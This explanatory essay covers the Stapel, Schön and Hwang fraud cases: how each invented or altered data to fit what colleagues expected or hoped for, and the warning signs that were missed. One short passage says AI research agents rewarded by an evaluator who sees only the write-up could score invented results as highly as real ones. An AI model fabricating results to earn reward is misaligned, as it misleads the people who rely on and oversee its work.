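# Fabricated results that fit expectations, and the warning signs colleagues missed

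## What Stapel, Schön and Hwang claimed and what investigators found

Scientific fraud in the strict sense is either fabrication or falsification. Fabrication means inventing data or results and reporting them as real. Falsification means altering, substituting or omitting real data so that the report misstates what the researcher found. American institutions define both terms in almost the same way, as in Berkeley Lab's *Research Misconduct* policy. Under the rules in the University of Pittsburgh's *Summary Investigative Report on Allegations of Possible Scientific Misconduct* (2006), honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct.

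Diederik Stapel in social psychology, Jan Hendrik Schön in solid-state physics and Hwang Woo-suk in stem-cell biology all published fraudulent results in leading journals. The truth about Hwang's first paper on human cloning took nearly two years to come out. Schön's results held physicists' attention for more than two years, and Stapel's fraud went undetected for at least seven. An official committee later examined each man's work, but the committees differed widely in how much they could prove.

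### Diederik Stapel

Stapel, a Dutch psychologist, studied how small cues in a situation shift people's judgements and behaviour. He worked at the University of Amsterdam from 1994 to 1999, became a professor at Groningen in 2000 and moved to Tilburg in September 2006, where he became dean of the social science faculty in 2010. He also taught his department's course on scientific ethics. When the scandal broke, Scientific American quoted the Oxford psychologist Miles Hewstone, who counted Stapel among the "bright thrusting young stars" of the field in the Netherlands.

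Stapel's findings were easy to retell. A 2011 paper in *Science* reported that untidy surroundings encourage stereotyping and discrimination. Another paper reported that the attributes of Saint Nicholas, such as his staff and mitre, prompt people to follow social norms. DutchNews' *Report into fraudulent researcher damns lack of critical culture* (2012) links his downfall to a third claim, that eating meat makes people antisocial and selfish.

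Three young researchers in Stapel's department exposed him. The fullest account is in the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' *Falende wetenschap* (2012), the joint final report of the three universities where he had worked, published in English as *Flawed science* (2012). After months of observation, the researchers had enough detail to show that something was wrong. At the end of August 2011 they went to the head of department, who went straight to the rector. Two earlier reports to academic staff, in 2010 and 2011, had led to nothing. Tilburg suspended Stapel in early September and dismissed him soon after. He admitted to the rector that he had faked data at Groningen as well.

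By October 2011 the committees had found fictitious data in at least thirty articles, according to the University of Groningen's *Diederik Stapel Report* (2011). The final count, on 28 November 2012, was 55 publications with established fraud, of which the Levelt Committee examined 34 for Tilburg and the Noort Committee examined 21 for Groningen. Ten doctoral dissertations that Stapel had supervised also contained chapters with fraudulent data. He fabricated some data sets, for questionnaires that nobody filled in, and falsified others by changing scores that a student assistant had typed in from real questionnaires. The committees found no sign that any co-author had knowingly helped him.

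The committees counted a publication among the 55 if at least one of its studies was fraudulent, so some of the 55 may also contain real data. They defined fraud fairly narrowly, as making up, altering or padding data, inventing statistical results, or seriously misdescribing how an experiment was set up. They called other breaches of the rules questionable research practices and did not count them. Journals later retracted slightly more than 55 papers. The total was 58 according to a December 2015 Retraction Watch headline, which Stanford University lists among its material on the case.

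It is less certain when the fraud began. The earliest publication with established fraud dates from 2004. For ten older or less well documented papers, the committees used a weaker verdict, "evidence of fraud", and the earliest of those appeared in 1996, when Stapel was still a junior researcher in Amsterdam. (Levelt, in a later letter, also gives ten; the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) gives eleven.) The Drenth Committee examined 32 publications from the Amsterdam years and could not find the original data for any of them. It had to judge from the printed numbers alone how likely they were to have come from a real experiment, and it stated that a high statistical probability of fraud is not legal proof.

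Stapel disputes this. He replied through his lawyer that, as far as he could remember, he had committed no fraud in Amsterdam. He called his practice there "grey", which included leaving out conditions and variables, and said that grey turned to black in Groningen. The two accounts are closer than they look, because leaving out conditions without saying so can count as falsification under the American definition. It seems safe to say that Stapel was misreporting results in the 1990s, but nobody can now show whether he was already inventing them.

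### Jan Hendrik Schön

Schön, a German physicist, started as an intern in 1997 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telecommunications company Lucent, according to CRN's *Bell Labs Fires Superconductivity Researcher*. The work that made him famous came out between 1998 and 2001, according to Times Higher Education.

Most of Schön's work concerned organic materials (carbon-based crystals and plastics) and a way of changing how they conduct electricity. The experimenter covers the material with a thin insulating film of aluminium oxide and applies a voltage across the film. The voltage draws charge to the surface underneath, and the more charge gathers there, the better the surface conducts. Schön reported that with enough charge, some of these materials lost all resistance and became superconductors. He also reported organic lasers and transistors made of single molecules. The investigators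 later wrote that the work, if valid, would represent "a remarkable number of major breakthroughs".

Other laboratories could not reproduce Schön's results. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), Bell Labs managers knew of some problems with his work by autumn 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. In spring 2002, physicists inside and outside the company pointed out that figures in different papers, supposedly from different experiments, looked suspiciously alike. In late May, management appointed a five-person committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University.

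The committee's findings appear in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002). By 20 June critics had raised allegations about 25 papers with a total of 20 co-authors. The committee selected 24 of these allegations to examine in detail and found misconduct in 16. It called six of the other eight troubling but not compelling, and the last two had no clear connection with any publication. Neither the 25 nor the 16 is a count of fraudulent papers, because the 25 are papers that critics had questioned and the 16 are allegations, some of which overlap. The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct. Bell Labs released the report in late September 2002 and fired Schön immediately.

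Schön had deleted virtually all his raw data files, which he blamed on a lack of computer memory, and no working device was left to test. Beasley and colleagues therefore could neither confirm nor refute his physical claims, but they showed that published curves did not come from the measurements they were supposed to represent. In the clearest case, a figure on superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene, the same curve appeared more than once under different labels. Schön admitted to mistakes, disagreed with several of the findings, and maintained that he had observed the effects he reported.

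Schön conceded that in one paper he had replaced part of a measured curve with a mathematical function. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told the committee. This was falsification if he had taken the measurement and fabrication if he had not. The raw files are gone, so there is no way to tell which it was, but the committee did not need to decide that to find misconduct.

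### Hwang Woo-suk

Hwang, a veterinarian by training, ran a cloning laboratory at Seoul National University. In his method, nuclear transfer, a researcher replaces the nucleus of a human egg with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, lets the egg develop for some days into an early embryo, and tries to grow embryonic stem cells from it. These cells can turn into any tissue of the body, and they carry the genes of the person who donated the body cell. Doctors could in principle use a patient's own cell to grow replacement tissue that the patient's immune system would accept.

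In 2004 Hwang's team reported in *Science* that they had done this once, and named the resulting cell line NT-1. In a second *Science* paper, published online in May 2005, they reported eleven more lines from the cells of sick and disabled patients. That August they announced in *Nature* that they had cloned a dog, an Afghan hound named Snuppy.

The case came apart within about two months, and it began with the ethics of egg donation. On 11 November 2005 Gerald Schatten, a biologist at Pittsburgh and the senior co-author of the second paper, learned that a member of Hwang's staff had donated eggs for the research, which Hwang had denied to him three days earlier. Schatten publicly broke off the collaboration on the next working day. Meanwhile the data had started to give way:

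- On 11 November the authors also sent *Science* a correction. They had claimed that seven of the eleven lines had passed a standard test, in which true stem cells grow into a tumour of mixed tissues. The number was three.
- On 4 December Hwang told the journal that some photographs in the online supplement were duplicates, by accident as he put it.
- Two days later the University of Pittsburgh received a letter about DNA tests that a Korean broadcaster's affiliate had obtained. They cast doubt on whether some of the lines came from the patients at all.
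- On 10 December Schatten heard first-hand testimony that eight of the lines did not exist, and on 12 December he wrote to *Science* to begin a retraction.
- On 15 December Seoul National University opened its own investigation.

Unlike the Dutch and American investigators, the university's committee could test the cells. On 23 December it announced that the team had fabricated the results for at least nine of the eleven lines, and Hwang resigned, as McCook reported in *Hwang faked results, says panel*. The committee's final report, on 10 January 2006, found that none of the eleven lines came from a cloned embryo. Neither did NT-1, whose DNA did not match the donor's. Extracts in Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication* show that the committee concluded the team had fabricated both the DNA analysis and the cell photographs in the 2004 paper. The committee also found that the cloned dog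 was genuine. *Korean cloning studies were fakes* (Parry, 2006) reports both verdicts.

Stapel and Schön acted alone, as far as anyone could establish, but Hwang probably did not. The University of Pittsburgh panel that examined Schatten's part thought several members of the Seoul group had likely taken part in the deception or known of it. One former member testified that the group had made pictures of lines 4 to 11 from cells of lines 2 and 3 at Hwang's insistence. The panel concluded that Schatten had probably not falsified anything and had not known of the deception. It still found him guilty of "research misbehavior", a lesser charge than misconduct, for failing in his responsibilities as a lead author.

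### Expected results and hoped-for results

Fabricated results have to be accepted by an evaluator. Here, that means anyone who judges a result and rewards it, such as a co-author who agrees to write it up, a referee, an editor or an employer. Schatten and the editors of *Science* evaluated Hwang's papers. Stapel's doctoral students, in practice, evaluated his data sets each time they accepted one and based a chapter on it.

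An invented result can suit an evaluator because it is expected or because it is hoped for. An expected result is one the evaluator's theory or stated hypothesis predicts. Stapel's doctoral students often had to write down what they thought an experiment would show before he gave them the data, which then mostly matched their predictions. A hoped-for result is one a field wants and thinks possible but has not yet achieved, and it may be far larger than anyone expected. Hwang's stem cells are a clear example, since nothing in biology ruled them out but nobody had made them. A Korean postage stamp already carried his promise to make paralysed people walk, according to The New York Times' *Researcher Faked Evidence of Human Cloning, Koreans Report* (2006). After his second paper was discredited, scientists still hoped the first would prove valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korean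 Created No Human Stem Cells*.

It is easy to confuse expected results, which a theory predicts, with hoped-for results, which a field wants, because both please the person judging them. A result can be either one without being the other. Stapel mainly fabricated expected results. Newspaper readers may well have found the meat study startling, but to a co-author with a written hypothesis, the numbers were just what the theory predicted. Schön's headline claims were hoped-for results, which he supported with expected details, such as suitably smooth curves. He did not always get the details right. One of his superconducting transitions was much sharper than physicists would expect from such a thin conducting layer. Hwang's first paper reported an almost purely hoped-for result. His second was partly expected, since anyone who believed in the first cell line had reason to think that more would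 follow.

The same question now arises for research agents, AI systems that plan, run and write up research with little human help. Training raises the score, or reward, that a human rater or another model gives their output. If that evaluator sees only the finished write-up, an invented result can score as high as a real one. Stapel's co-authors and Hwang's referees were in roughly the same position as such an evaluator.

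To catch an invented result, an evaluator needs a warning sign, meaning a feature of the data, the account or the procedure that is much more likely if the result was fabricated than if it was real. This difference in likelihood matters more than how odd the feature looks. The same photograph labeled as two different cell lines is a warning sign. A clerical error can produce one such pair, but four in one paper, as in Hwang's supplement, are harder to explain that way. A spectacular result is a weak sign on its own, because a real breakthrough would also be spectacular. Missing raw data fall somewhere between these two in strength. Honest researchers lose files and break equipment, but they seldom lose nearly every file and every working device behind several years of discoveries.

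## How Stapel made data to fit his co-authors' predictions

Most of the fraud that the Levelt Committee found in Stapel's Tilburg work followed one procedure. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees reconstructed it from interviews with his co-authors, materials they had kept, and some things Stapel told the committees. Nearly all of the procedure was ordinary research. Stapel faked only the data collection, and he made sure that nobody else took part in it.

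### The usual procedure at Tilburg

Stapel began by working one-to-one, usually with a research master's student, a doctoral student or a postdoc, but sometimes with a senior colleague. Together they chose a research question, developed a theory that answered it, and planned an experiment in detail on paper to test the theory. The committees credited Stapel with a wide knowledge of the literature and a real talent for devising experimental manipulations, the small changes in a situation whose effect an experiment measures.

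Next the partner prepared everything the experiment would need, in the full quantities: an exact description of the set-up, detailed instructions for the people who would run it on site, questionnaires, pictures to show the participants and sweets to reward them.

Stapel often also asked the partner for a table of the outcomes they expected for every hypothesis. For an experiment on whether untidy rooms make people stereotype others, the table might give an average stereotyping score for people in a tidy room, a higher one for people in an untidy room, and which differences should be statistically significant.

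Up to this point nothing was wrong. Stapel then said he would run the experiment at schools. He claimed to have excellent contacts at many schools around the country, all happy to take part as long as they dealt with him personally. In return, he supposedly gave talks at the schools and sometimes donated computers and projectors. Paid assistants supposedly helped collect the answers and coded them.

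Stapel told the Levelt Committee that he had loaded the questionnaires and other materials into his car and thrown them into a skip. They included chocolate bars meant for one of the experiments. He then sat at his computer with a blank questionnaire and made up a data file to match it.

Stapel gave the partner the results a few weeks later, a plausible length of time for fieldwork. Sometimes he handed over the whole data file for analysis. At other times he supplied finished tables of averages, standard errors, reliabilities and test results. A partner who received only the tables could start writing the article at once, but never saw any individual answers.

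Writing down a prediction before seeing the data is normally good practice because it stops researchers from looking at the results first and then claiming to have expected them. But this safeguard only works if the prediction cannot influence the data. At Tilburg, Stapel received his co-authors' written predictions before he fabricated the data, so he knew what results they would find convincing. When the numbers matched the table of predictions, they looked like a successful test of an advance prediction, which is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. Co-authors who had followed the rules carefully therefore had more reason to believe the result.

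It is unclear how closely Stapel worked from these tables. When the committees put their reconstruction to him, he declined to explain exactly how he made the data, because he found it hard to talk about. He said only that he had no system and had changed things quickly because he did not really want to know about it.

### Altered data, added data and "old" data

Stapel sometimes altered real data, as well as inventing it. At Groningen his doctoral students often collected data themselves. A student assistant typed in the answers and sent the file to Stapel, who already had the doctoral student's predictions. In some cases he changed the data before passing the file on to the doctoral student. For some of these files, the committees obtained both the assistant's version and the one the doctoral student received, so they could see what Stapel had changed. This is probably the firmest evidence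 in the case, since it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on a statistical argument.

He did much the same at least once at Tilburg. A study really took place, Stapel received the raw data, and a few weeks later the doctoral student got a table of improved results.

In another case, at Groningen, Stapel added data. After a journal sent comments on a paper, he took the original data set back for further analysis. It later emerged that the file had grown by about ten observations and that the data now confirmed every hypothesis.

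Ten well-chosen invented observations can rescue a failed study. Suppose that two groups of thirty people average 4.0 and 4.4 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.3 in each group. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. If a researcher then adds five invented people who score 2 to the lower group and five who score 7 to the higher one, the gap grows to about 1.1 points and becomes clearly significant on a standard test. The method is attractive to a fraudster because it changes the result while leaving most of the data real. In this example, sixty of the seventy rows are real, so a co-author who compared part of the file with the original questionnaires might find no discrepancy.

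With colleagues, Stapel sometimes skipped the joint design. While discussing their research, he would mention that he had an old, unused data set that was just what they needed. The colleague received it soon afterwards and wrote a good article, with Stapel as co-author. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, drawing on the Chronicle of Higher Education, reports that he started these conversations by asking colleagues what they were working on. These colleagues didn't need to write a table of expected outcomes because they had already told Stapel what the data should show.

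Stapel also took advantage of having worked at two universities. He told people in Groningen that data came from the psychology laboratory in Tilburg, and people in Tilburg that data came from Groningen. Each group could then assume that someone at the other university had seen the experiment.

In the boldest variant, which involved the least work, Stapel invented entire studies and claimed to have run them himself. One supposedly took place at a railway station with assistants whom nobody knew. The co-author only helped to write the article and never received the data.

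### What his partners could see

In the usual procedure, everything a partner saw before the data arrived was genuine, including the theory and the questionnaires, which the partner had prepared by hand. The committees stress that Stapel took care to make the whole course of a study look realistic. Packing several boxes of questionnaires gave a partner good evidence that an experiment was about to happen, which was easy to mistake for evidence that it had happened.

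Stapel kept the data collection hidden from his colleagues. The assistants and schools reported only to him. When colleagues asked for his contacts at the schools, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, he refused, saying he didn't want the pupils bothered because he needed them for later studies. An honest supervisor might give the same answer. At lab meetings, he also made it clear that he did not welcome questions about how he got his data.

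The Levelt Committee examined 46 articles that reported experiments. It obtained data for 38 of them, but completed questionnaires for only two of those 38. Honest researchers also throw away old questionnaires, so their absence proves little about any single article. But it shows how rarely anyone could compare a data file with the answers it supposedly recorded.

When Stapel came to Groningen in 2000, the department had trouble getting enough participants. He brought from Amsterdam the idea of regular testing days on which students had to take part in experiments, and he helped set up a data laboratory. This real supply of data gave his colleagues an innocent explanation for how one man could have so many data sets. Several people told the Noort Committee that foreign researchers wanted to work with him partly because of his access to data.

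Stapel's students had little reason to object to the arrangement, since typing in questionnaires is dull and they regarded the help as a luxury. Some also took his closeness to the data as a sign of commitment to their projects. Most had a second supervisor, who concentrated on the writing and the argument and paid little attention to where the numbers came from.

Some doctoral students in the Groningen group had poor data and could not get good results from them. People who had worked there told the Noort Committee that this was part of the reason nobody seriously suspected fraud. They attributed the beautiful data to strong theorising, an explanation that would have been much harder to believe if every study had worked.

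When Stapel's students got poor results, the data were probably real and he had not touched them. This explanation is simpler than supposing that he left some students with bad results on purpose, as cover, which the evidence does not require. The Noort Committee examined thirteen Groningen dissertations and found fraud in seven. In the other six, either Stapel was the supervisor in name only or the student had kept control of all the data throughout. If the poor results were real, they helped make the invented ones credible.

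The Levelt Committee considered whether any of the Tilburg doctoral students had known that the data were invented, or had been culpably ignorant of it. It found that none had and that they should keep their degrees, and the Noort Committee reached the same conclusion about those at Groningen. It seems right to excuse a student who had designed a study, packed the boxes and received a plausible file, but less obviously right to excuse an established researcher who accepted an old data set of unknown origin. The committees did think that some co-authors should have been more critical.

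### How invented data displaced real data

The Tilburg doctoral students whose dissertations contained invented data had also collected data themselves for studies of their own. The committees found that these studies never led to publications. The students' findings were markedly less interesting than the results in the data Stapel supplied.

A doctoral student has limited time and writes up whatever looks most promising. Real experiments in social psychology often give small or mixed effects, while Stapel's data showed large, clean ones that agreed with the hypothesis. A student who had both kinds of data and picked the more interesting study would therefore pick the invented one, even if nobody suppressed the real data.

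In a made-up example, a student has ten studies, five based on her own data and five on data her supervisor fabricated. All five fabricated studies come out as predicted, but only one of her own does. If she publishes only the studies that worked, five of her six published studies are fabricated, compared with half of the ten she started with. The outcome at Tilburg was worse, since none of these students' own studies were published.

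A dull or failed result is often evidence that an effect is small, depends on particular conditions, or does not exist. If that result goes unpublished while an invented success appears in a journal, later researchers see only evidence in favour of the effect. The committees note that people outside Tilburg and Groningen also spent much time and money trying in vain to repeat Stapel's findings or build on them.

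Stapel treated his own real data in the same way. In an interview with Stapel for *Can a Longtime Fraud Help Fix Science?*, Bartlett (2015) brought up the *Science* paper on untidy surroundings and stereotyping. According to Stapel's memoir, he had tried the experiment early on with real participants, and it had not worked. The paper, published in 2011, reported a successful result and is on the Levelt Committee's list of fraudulent publications.

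His colleagues would not have found it odd for a real study to be dropped because it had failed or was less interesting than the others. The committees found that some co-authors who had fabricated nothing also ran several similar experiments and submitted only the one or two that gave the expected result.

### Stapel's own account

Stapel published a memoir, *Ontsporing* ("Derailment"), in 2012, and Nicholas Brown's English translation, *Faking Science*, followed in 2014. In the foreword, Stapel (2014) calls the book his "personal, selective, biased story". In *Derailed*, a review of the Dutch edition, the psychologists Borsboom and Wagenmakers (2013) found it captivating but transparently self-serving. They also noticed that he had built the last chapter partly from sentences by Raymond Carver and James Joyce, which he printed without quotation marks and acknowledged only in an appendix.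 The book's candid tone is not enough reason to accept its claims as fact.

*How Diederik Stapel Became A Science Fraud*, by the blogger Neuroskeptic, reprints at length Stapel's account of the first time he changed a number, in his office at Groningen. He had thought the hypothesis through from the literature. This was his third experiment on the subject, the first two had gone well, and other groups were getting good results with similar work. But the new data did not quite fit. He changed a 2 into a 4 and a 3 into a 5, undid both changes, and then put them back. He writes that the real outcome was not "how everyone could see that it logically had to be". When he ran the analysis again, the results matched that expectation.

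In the memoir's account, the first result Stapel fabricated was the one he expected. He was so sure of the theory that he assumed the data were wrong. This account also suits him, because it places his first fraud in Groningen rather than Amsterdam. A piece he published in 2000, long before anyone accused him, is better evidence of his attitude. He wrote that when an experiment fails to deliver, "we blame the experiment, not our theory", and that he saw no problem with this. The committees quote the piece in their report.

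Stapel described a routine for his later fabrication. He preferred to work at home, late in the evening. He listed the projects and the effects he had to produce, typed in scores row by row and ran the first analyses. These often failed to give the planned results, so he altered the scores until every analysis did. This seems to conflict with his statement to the Levelt Committee that there was no system, though perhaps he only meant that he had no fixed rule for choosing the numbers. He also told the committees that by the Tilburg years the way he invented data had become ever crazier, faster and stranger.

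Stapel gave differing explanations for why he did it. He told Bartlett that he had wanted certainty more than other people do, and that scientists look for clear, simple answers and find it harder to publish without them. In the same interview he agreed, after a long pause, that he had been more interested in status than in truth. He told the Noort Committee he had believed he was helping his doctoral students by getting them through the most tedious part of research as fast as possible. He said he realized only later that falsifying someone's data is a strange way to help them. These motives can't be verified, and all of them may have played a part.

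His remarks about plausibility are more useful, because readers can compare them with what he published. He made them to Yudhijit Bhattacharjee for a 2013 New York Times Magazine profile, and Scientific American's *The continuum between outright fraud and "sloppy science"* reproduces them. Stapel said he read the literature extensively and always checked that an experiment was reasonable and followed from earlier research. He aimed for "just this extra step that everybody was waiting for". A finding had to be new and exciting, but also very likely given what people already knew.

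The committees classed Stapel's fabrication as "naive", meaning that he filled in the data file by hand in a simple way instead of using a statistical method that imitates real data. Data invented this way almost always differ from real data, and his did, for instance in showing effects that were far too large. Borsboom and Wagenmakers likewise call his technique remarkably unsophisticated, even clumsy. His students at Groningen knew that statistics was neither his strength nor his main interest, and they took their statistical questions to others.

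Yet the committees also describe his approach as ingenious, and both descriptions are accurate. Stapel took great care over the theory, the materials and the story of how he got the data, and much less over the numbers. He could get away with this because his partners ran the planned analyses and checked whether the averages differed in the predicted direction and whether the tests were significant. By his own account, he had run those analyses the night before and kept changing the scores until the results came out right. He had not adjusted features of the data that were not part of any hypothesis, such as how much the scores varied from one person to the next.

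## How Schön and Hwang supplied the results their fields hoped for

Stapel often had his co-author's predictions on paper before he made up the numbers. Schön and Hwang had no such written predictions, but they did not need them because specialists in their fields had talked for years about the results they wanted and knew what good evidence for them would look like.

### What physicists wanted from organic materials

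Most of Schön's famous claims depended on a field-effect transistor, the type of switch used in computer chips. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes the version he said he had built. Two electrical contacts, the source and the drain, touch a thin crystal. A third contact, the gate, sits on the insulating film that covers the crystal. A voltage on the gate draws charge to the crystal's surface, and this charge can carry a current from source to drain, so the gate can switch the current on and off.

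Silicon already did this very well. The journalist Eugenie Reich explained to Kuper-Smith in *Eugenie Reich (Part 1)* that organic materials were attractive because plastics bend. Engineers imagined electronics in fabrics or in sheets as thin as paper. Crystals of small organic molecules such as pentacene are as rigid as silicon, but chemists can make them very pure, and physicists wanted to use them to learn how well charge can move through organic matter at best.

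Physicists also wanted to use the gate to change a material's electrical properties. The usual way to give an insulator more mobile charge is chemical doping, which adds foreign atoms that donate or capture electrons. These atoms disturb the crystal, and some materials are hard to dope. For example, nobody had managed to give carbon-60, a football-shaped molecule, extra positive charge chemically. A gate adds charge without adding atoms, so a physicist might turn a single crystal from an insulator into a metal, and perhaps then into a superconductor, by raising the voltage.

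The insulating film stood in the way, because it breaks down if the electric field across it gets too strong. A standard formula gives the charge that a field can hold at the surface:

n = εE / e

Here n is the number of charges per unit area, E is the field in the film, e is the charge of one electron, and ε (the permittivity) measures how strongly the insulator responds to the field. For aluminium oxide, ε is about nine times its value in empty space. Schön reported superconductivity in a plastic at about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ charges per square centimetre, which corresponds to a field of roughly 50 million volts per centimetre. Physics Today gave an estimate of up to 80 million volts per centimetre for the superconductivity he claimed. Arthur Ramirez's group at Los Alamos tried to reproduce the work and reached about 15 million.

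Physicists therefore already knew which step was blocking them. The physicist David Goodstein explains in his essay *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön* (2002) that other groups could not reach the necessary fields, and that Schön claimed to have done so with a modest machine at his old university in Konstanz. Anyone who accepted that he had made the film had much less trouble accepting the rest, since other groups would have tried the remaining experiments themselves with such a film.

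### A plastic superconductor and a molecular switch

Schön's first task at Bell Labs was much more modest. He had to show charge moving through very pure crystals without impurities getting in its way. According to Reich, he couldn't get such data and was frustrated that he couldn't publish. His data sets from that time have altered ends, which make the curves look like those of a purer crystal, and the alterations coincide with his first success in publishing. *Lessons from Schon* (2009), a notice of extracts from Reich's book *Plastic Fantastic* (2009), describes the early steps as "colleague-pleasing fibs".

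In 1999 Schön presented measurements of how easily charge moves through pentacene. According to *Philip Ball asks if fraud is a result of communication breakdowns*, they looked better than anything the leading experts had achieved. By the summer of 2000 the claims included a laser made from an organic crystal and driven directly by electric current. Physics Today's *Organic Material Debuts as Both an Injection Laser and a Superconductor* (2000) called this a "long-sought goal" and reported that the conference audience was "blown away" by the talk, which Schön's senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg, gave.

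The polythiophene paper followed in March 2001. Polythiophene is a plastic that can conduct electricity. Chemists could already dope some plastics until they conducted about as well as metals, but nobody had seen one lose all resistance. *Gate-induced superconductivity in a solution-processed organic polymer film* (2001) reported that a polythiophene film did so below about 2.35 kelvin, just above absolute zero.

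Physicists had a good idea of how polythiophene should behave if it became a superconductor, although no established theory had predicted that it would. The plastic dries into a film of tiny ordered crystals with disordered material between them, so its resistance should fall on cooling much as it does in other superconductors made of small grains. Extra disorder should weaken the superconductivity, and a strong magnetic field should destroy it.

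Schön and his co-authors reported all of this, according to Physics World's *Physicists create first superconducting polymer* (2001). The magazine called the magnetic field the "acid test" of a true superconductor. It also mentioned strong hints that the standard explanation of superconductivity applied, in which crystal vibrations help electrons pair up and flow without resistance. Seven months later, Schön's group published *Plastic Josephson junctions* (2001), on devices that join two superconducting regions through a weak link. The paper described the observations as "in accordance with" that explanation.

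Chip makers had been shrinking transistors for decades, and a switch made of one molecule was the natural end of that process. Schön's group reported a transistor made from a single layer of molecules in *Nature* on 18 October 2001 and one made from a single molecule in *Science* on 8 November, according to Physics World's *Molecular electronics claims called into question* (2002).

Theory gave physicists reason to expect that a transistor made from a layer one molecule thick would fail. Its source and drain are only a nanometre or two apart, and metal contacts that close together shield the space between them from an outside field, so a gate should have little control over the current. Schön nevertheless reported strong switching. In her review of Reich's book *Plastic Fantastic*, the physicist Myriam Sarachik (2009) lists impossible features of his devices, including electric fields that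 reach farther than the laws of electricity allow.

Tom Theis, who directed physical sciences at IBM Research, told CBS News that the transistor paper was written "as if these were expected results" (*Star Scientist Falls From The Heavens*). That may be how the paper persuaded people, though it didn't persuade everybody. IBM and a group at Delft University of Technology both tried to build the single-layer transistor, but neither had any significant success, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Another nail in Schon’s research coffin* (2003).

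### How Schön made the figures

Schön had deleted his raw files, but drafts of his papers still contained the processed numbers behind many of the graphs. Beasley and colleagues could therefore compare the curves number by number.

In the simplest cases, Schön presented a whole data set as the behaviour of a different material or device. Elsewhere he reused one curve, or only part of one. The current-voltage curves in the two molecular papers have the same random noise at both ends, and the high-voltage end also appears in a 2000 paper on pentacene. Schön said that he had mixed up the figures, and he published a correction. The implausible molecular transistor looked ordinary on the page partly because some of the evidence for it was a curve he had already published for a larger, more conventional transistor.

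Schön sometimes changed his data very little, as in the polythiophene figure. It plots resistance against temperature for four amounts of surface charge, and only the curve for the most charge shows superconductivity. The committee found that, apart from a single point, this curve was the one for the next-highest charge divided by 3.96. To use made-up values, resistances of 39.6, 36.0 and 32.9 on the ordinary curve would become 10.0, 9.1 and 8.3 on the superconducting one. Dividing by a constant preserves a curve's shape, including its irregularities. The one point that did not fit lay below the temperature at which superconductivity supposedly began, so only that point made the curve's shape differ from an ordinary conductor's.

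Schön also calculated curves from equations, including one from the carbon-60 work that he said would look better smooth. In an unpublished but widely read account of how he made his insulating films, the voltages at which the films failed followed an almost perfect bell curve. Physicists expected a different distribution for such failures. He probably made these numbers up, knowing roughly what tidy data look like but not what this measurement should give.

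Schön duplicated data at least once because a referee wanted more evidence. Reich told Kuper-Smith that a reviewer for *Nature* had asked for data from more organic molecules. Schön supplied data that satisfied the reviewer, and the paper was published. The added data later turned out to be copied from elsewhere in the same paper.

Schön also kept other people away from the measurements. Colleagues supplied crystals, but he made nearly all the devices and measured them alone, and no co-author witnessed any of the most important results. He had begun coating crystals in Konstanz while he waited for an American visa, and he kept using the machine there after he moved. When people at Bell Labs asked to see a device, he said that it was in Germany, that he had forgotten to bring it, or that it had broken in his luggage. As with Stapel's schools, the place where the data supposedly came from was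 real, and colleagues had an ordinary reason for never having seen the work.

### Whether Schön had seen the effects

Schön told the committee that he had substituted curves and used mathematical functions to give a "more convincing representation of behavior that was nonetheless observed". The committee did not accept this excuse, because these practices are misconduct whether or not the effects he claimed to have observed were real.

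Goodstein thinks Schön believed in his results. In the fraud cases Goodstein has studied, the culprit always thought he knew the right answer and wanted to add it to the scientific record without doing the work. Goodstein quotes Schön's reply to the committee, in which Schön predicts that other researchers will reproduce his results.

Reich disagrees. She argues that a scientist who has really seen a remarkable effect tries to persuade others with the same evidence that persuaded him. He may be wrong and stubborn, but he has no reason to hide the evidence or lie about the experiment. Schön did both, so she concludes that he knew he had not seen the effects.

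Her argument seems the stronger one about what he had observed, but it does not settle what he believed about nature. He could have expected plastics to superconduct one day while knowing that he had never seen one do it. That belief would fit both his prediction and his concealment.

It is also unclear how many experiments Schön did. His co-author Christian Kloc told Physics Today that he had watched Schön make measurements. Douglas Natelson, a physicist who worked at Bell Labs for two years during Schön's most productive period, wrote in the comments on the blog post *Anyone read this yet?* (2009) that he never saw Schön sign out a container of liquid helium, which his low-temperature experiments would have needed, or prepare devices in the cleanroom. Natelson added that Schön claimed at the time to be doing many of the measurements in Konstanz. Schön probably did run some real experiments,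 but neither account shows that he ran the ones that made him famous.

### How Schön learned what would convince people

Reich based *Plastic Fantastic* on interviews with 125 scientists and editors, and obtained the correspondence between editors and referees on 17 of Schön's submissions. The historian of science David Kaiser, summarizing this material in a review for American Scientist (2009), writes that Schön tried to make his fakes fit in rather than stand out, and adjusted the data to match established predictions.

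Much of the guidance came from theorists at Bell Labs. Reich called Schön a "mirror of the fantasies of the theoretical physicists". As she told Kuper-Smith, he listened to one colleague's idea of how an effect should look, produced data to match, and asked another colleague what the data meant. Schön didn't need to understand the effect himself, because the first physicist had supplied the understanding. The second noticed that Schön didn't seem to understand his own results and took this as a sign of honesty, since it seemed impossible to invent an effect without understanding it.

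Criticism helped Schön in the same way. When someone objected to a data set, he learned what was wrong with it and could correct it before anyone else looked. When other laboratories reported that certain settings had failed, he passed this on as advice to the next group that asked. Referees asked whether he had checked for one effect or measured another, and according to Kaiser, he learned from their reports exactly what would convince sceptics. Such questions improve an honest author's paper, but Schön could answer them without doing the experiment, and each answer made the claim look more thoroughly tested.

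Peter Littlewood, a physicist quoted in Reich's book, at first could not believe that one person had made all of it up. "Then I realized, we all made it up," he said. Don Monroe, who served on the investigating committee, repeats the remark in the comments on *Anyone read this yet?* and agrees that Schön crafted his great results to match people's expectations. He adds that Reich never got a full account from Schön. The claim that Schön took his target values from others therefore relies on what colleagues remember telling him and on referees' letters.

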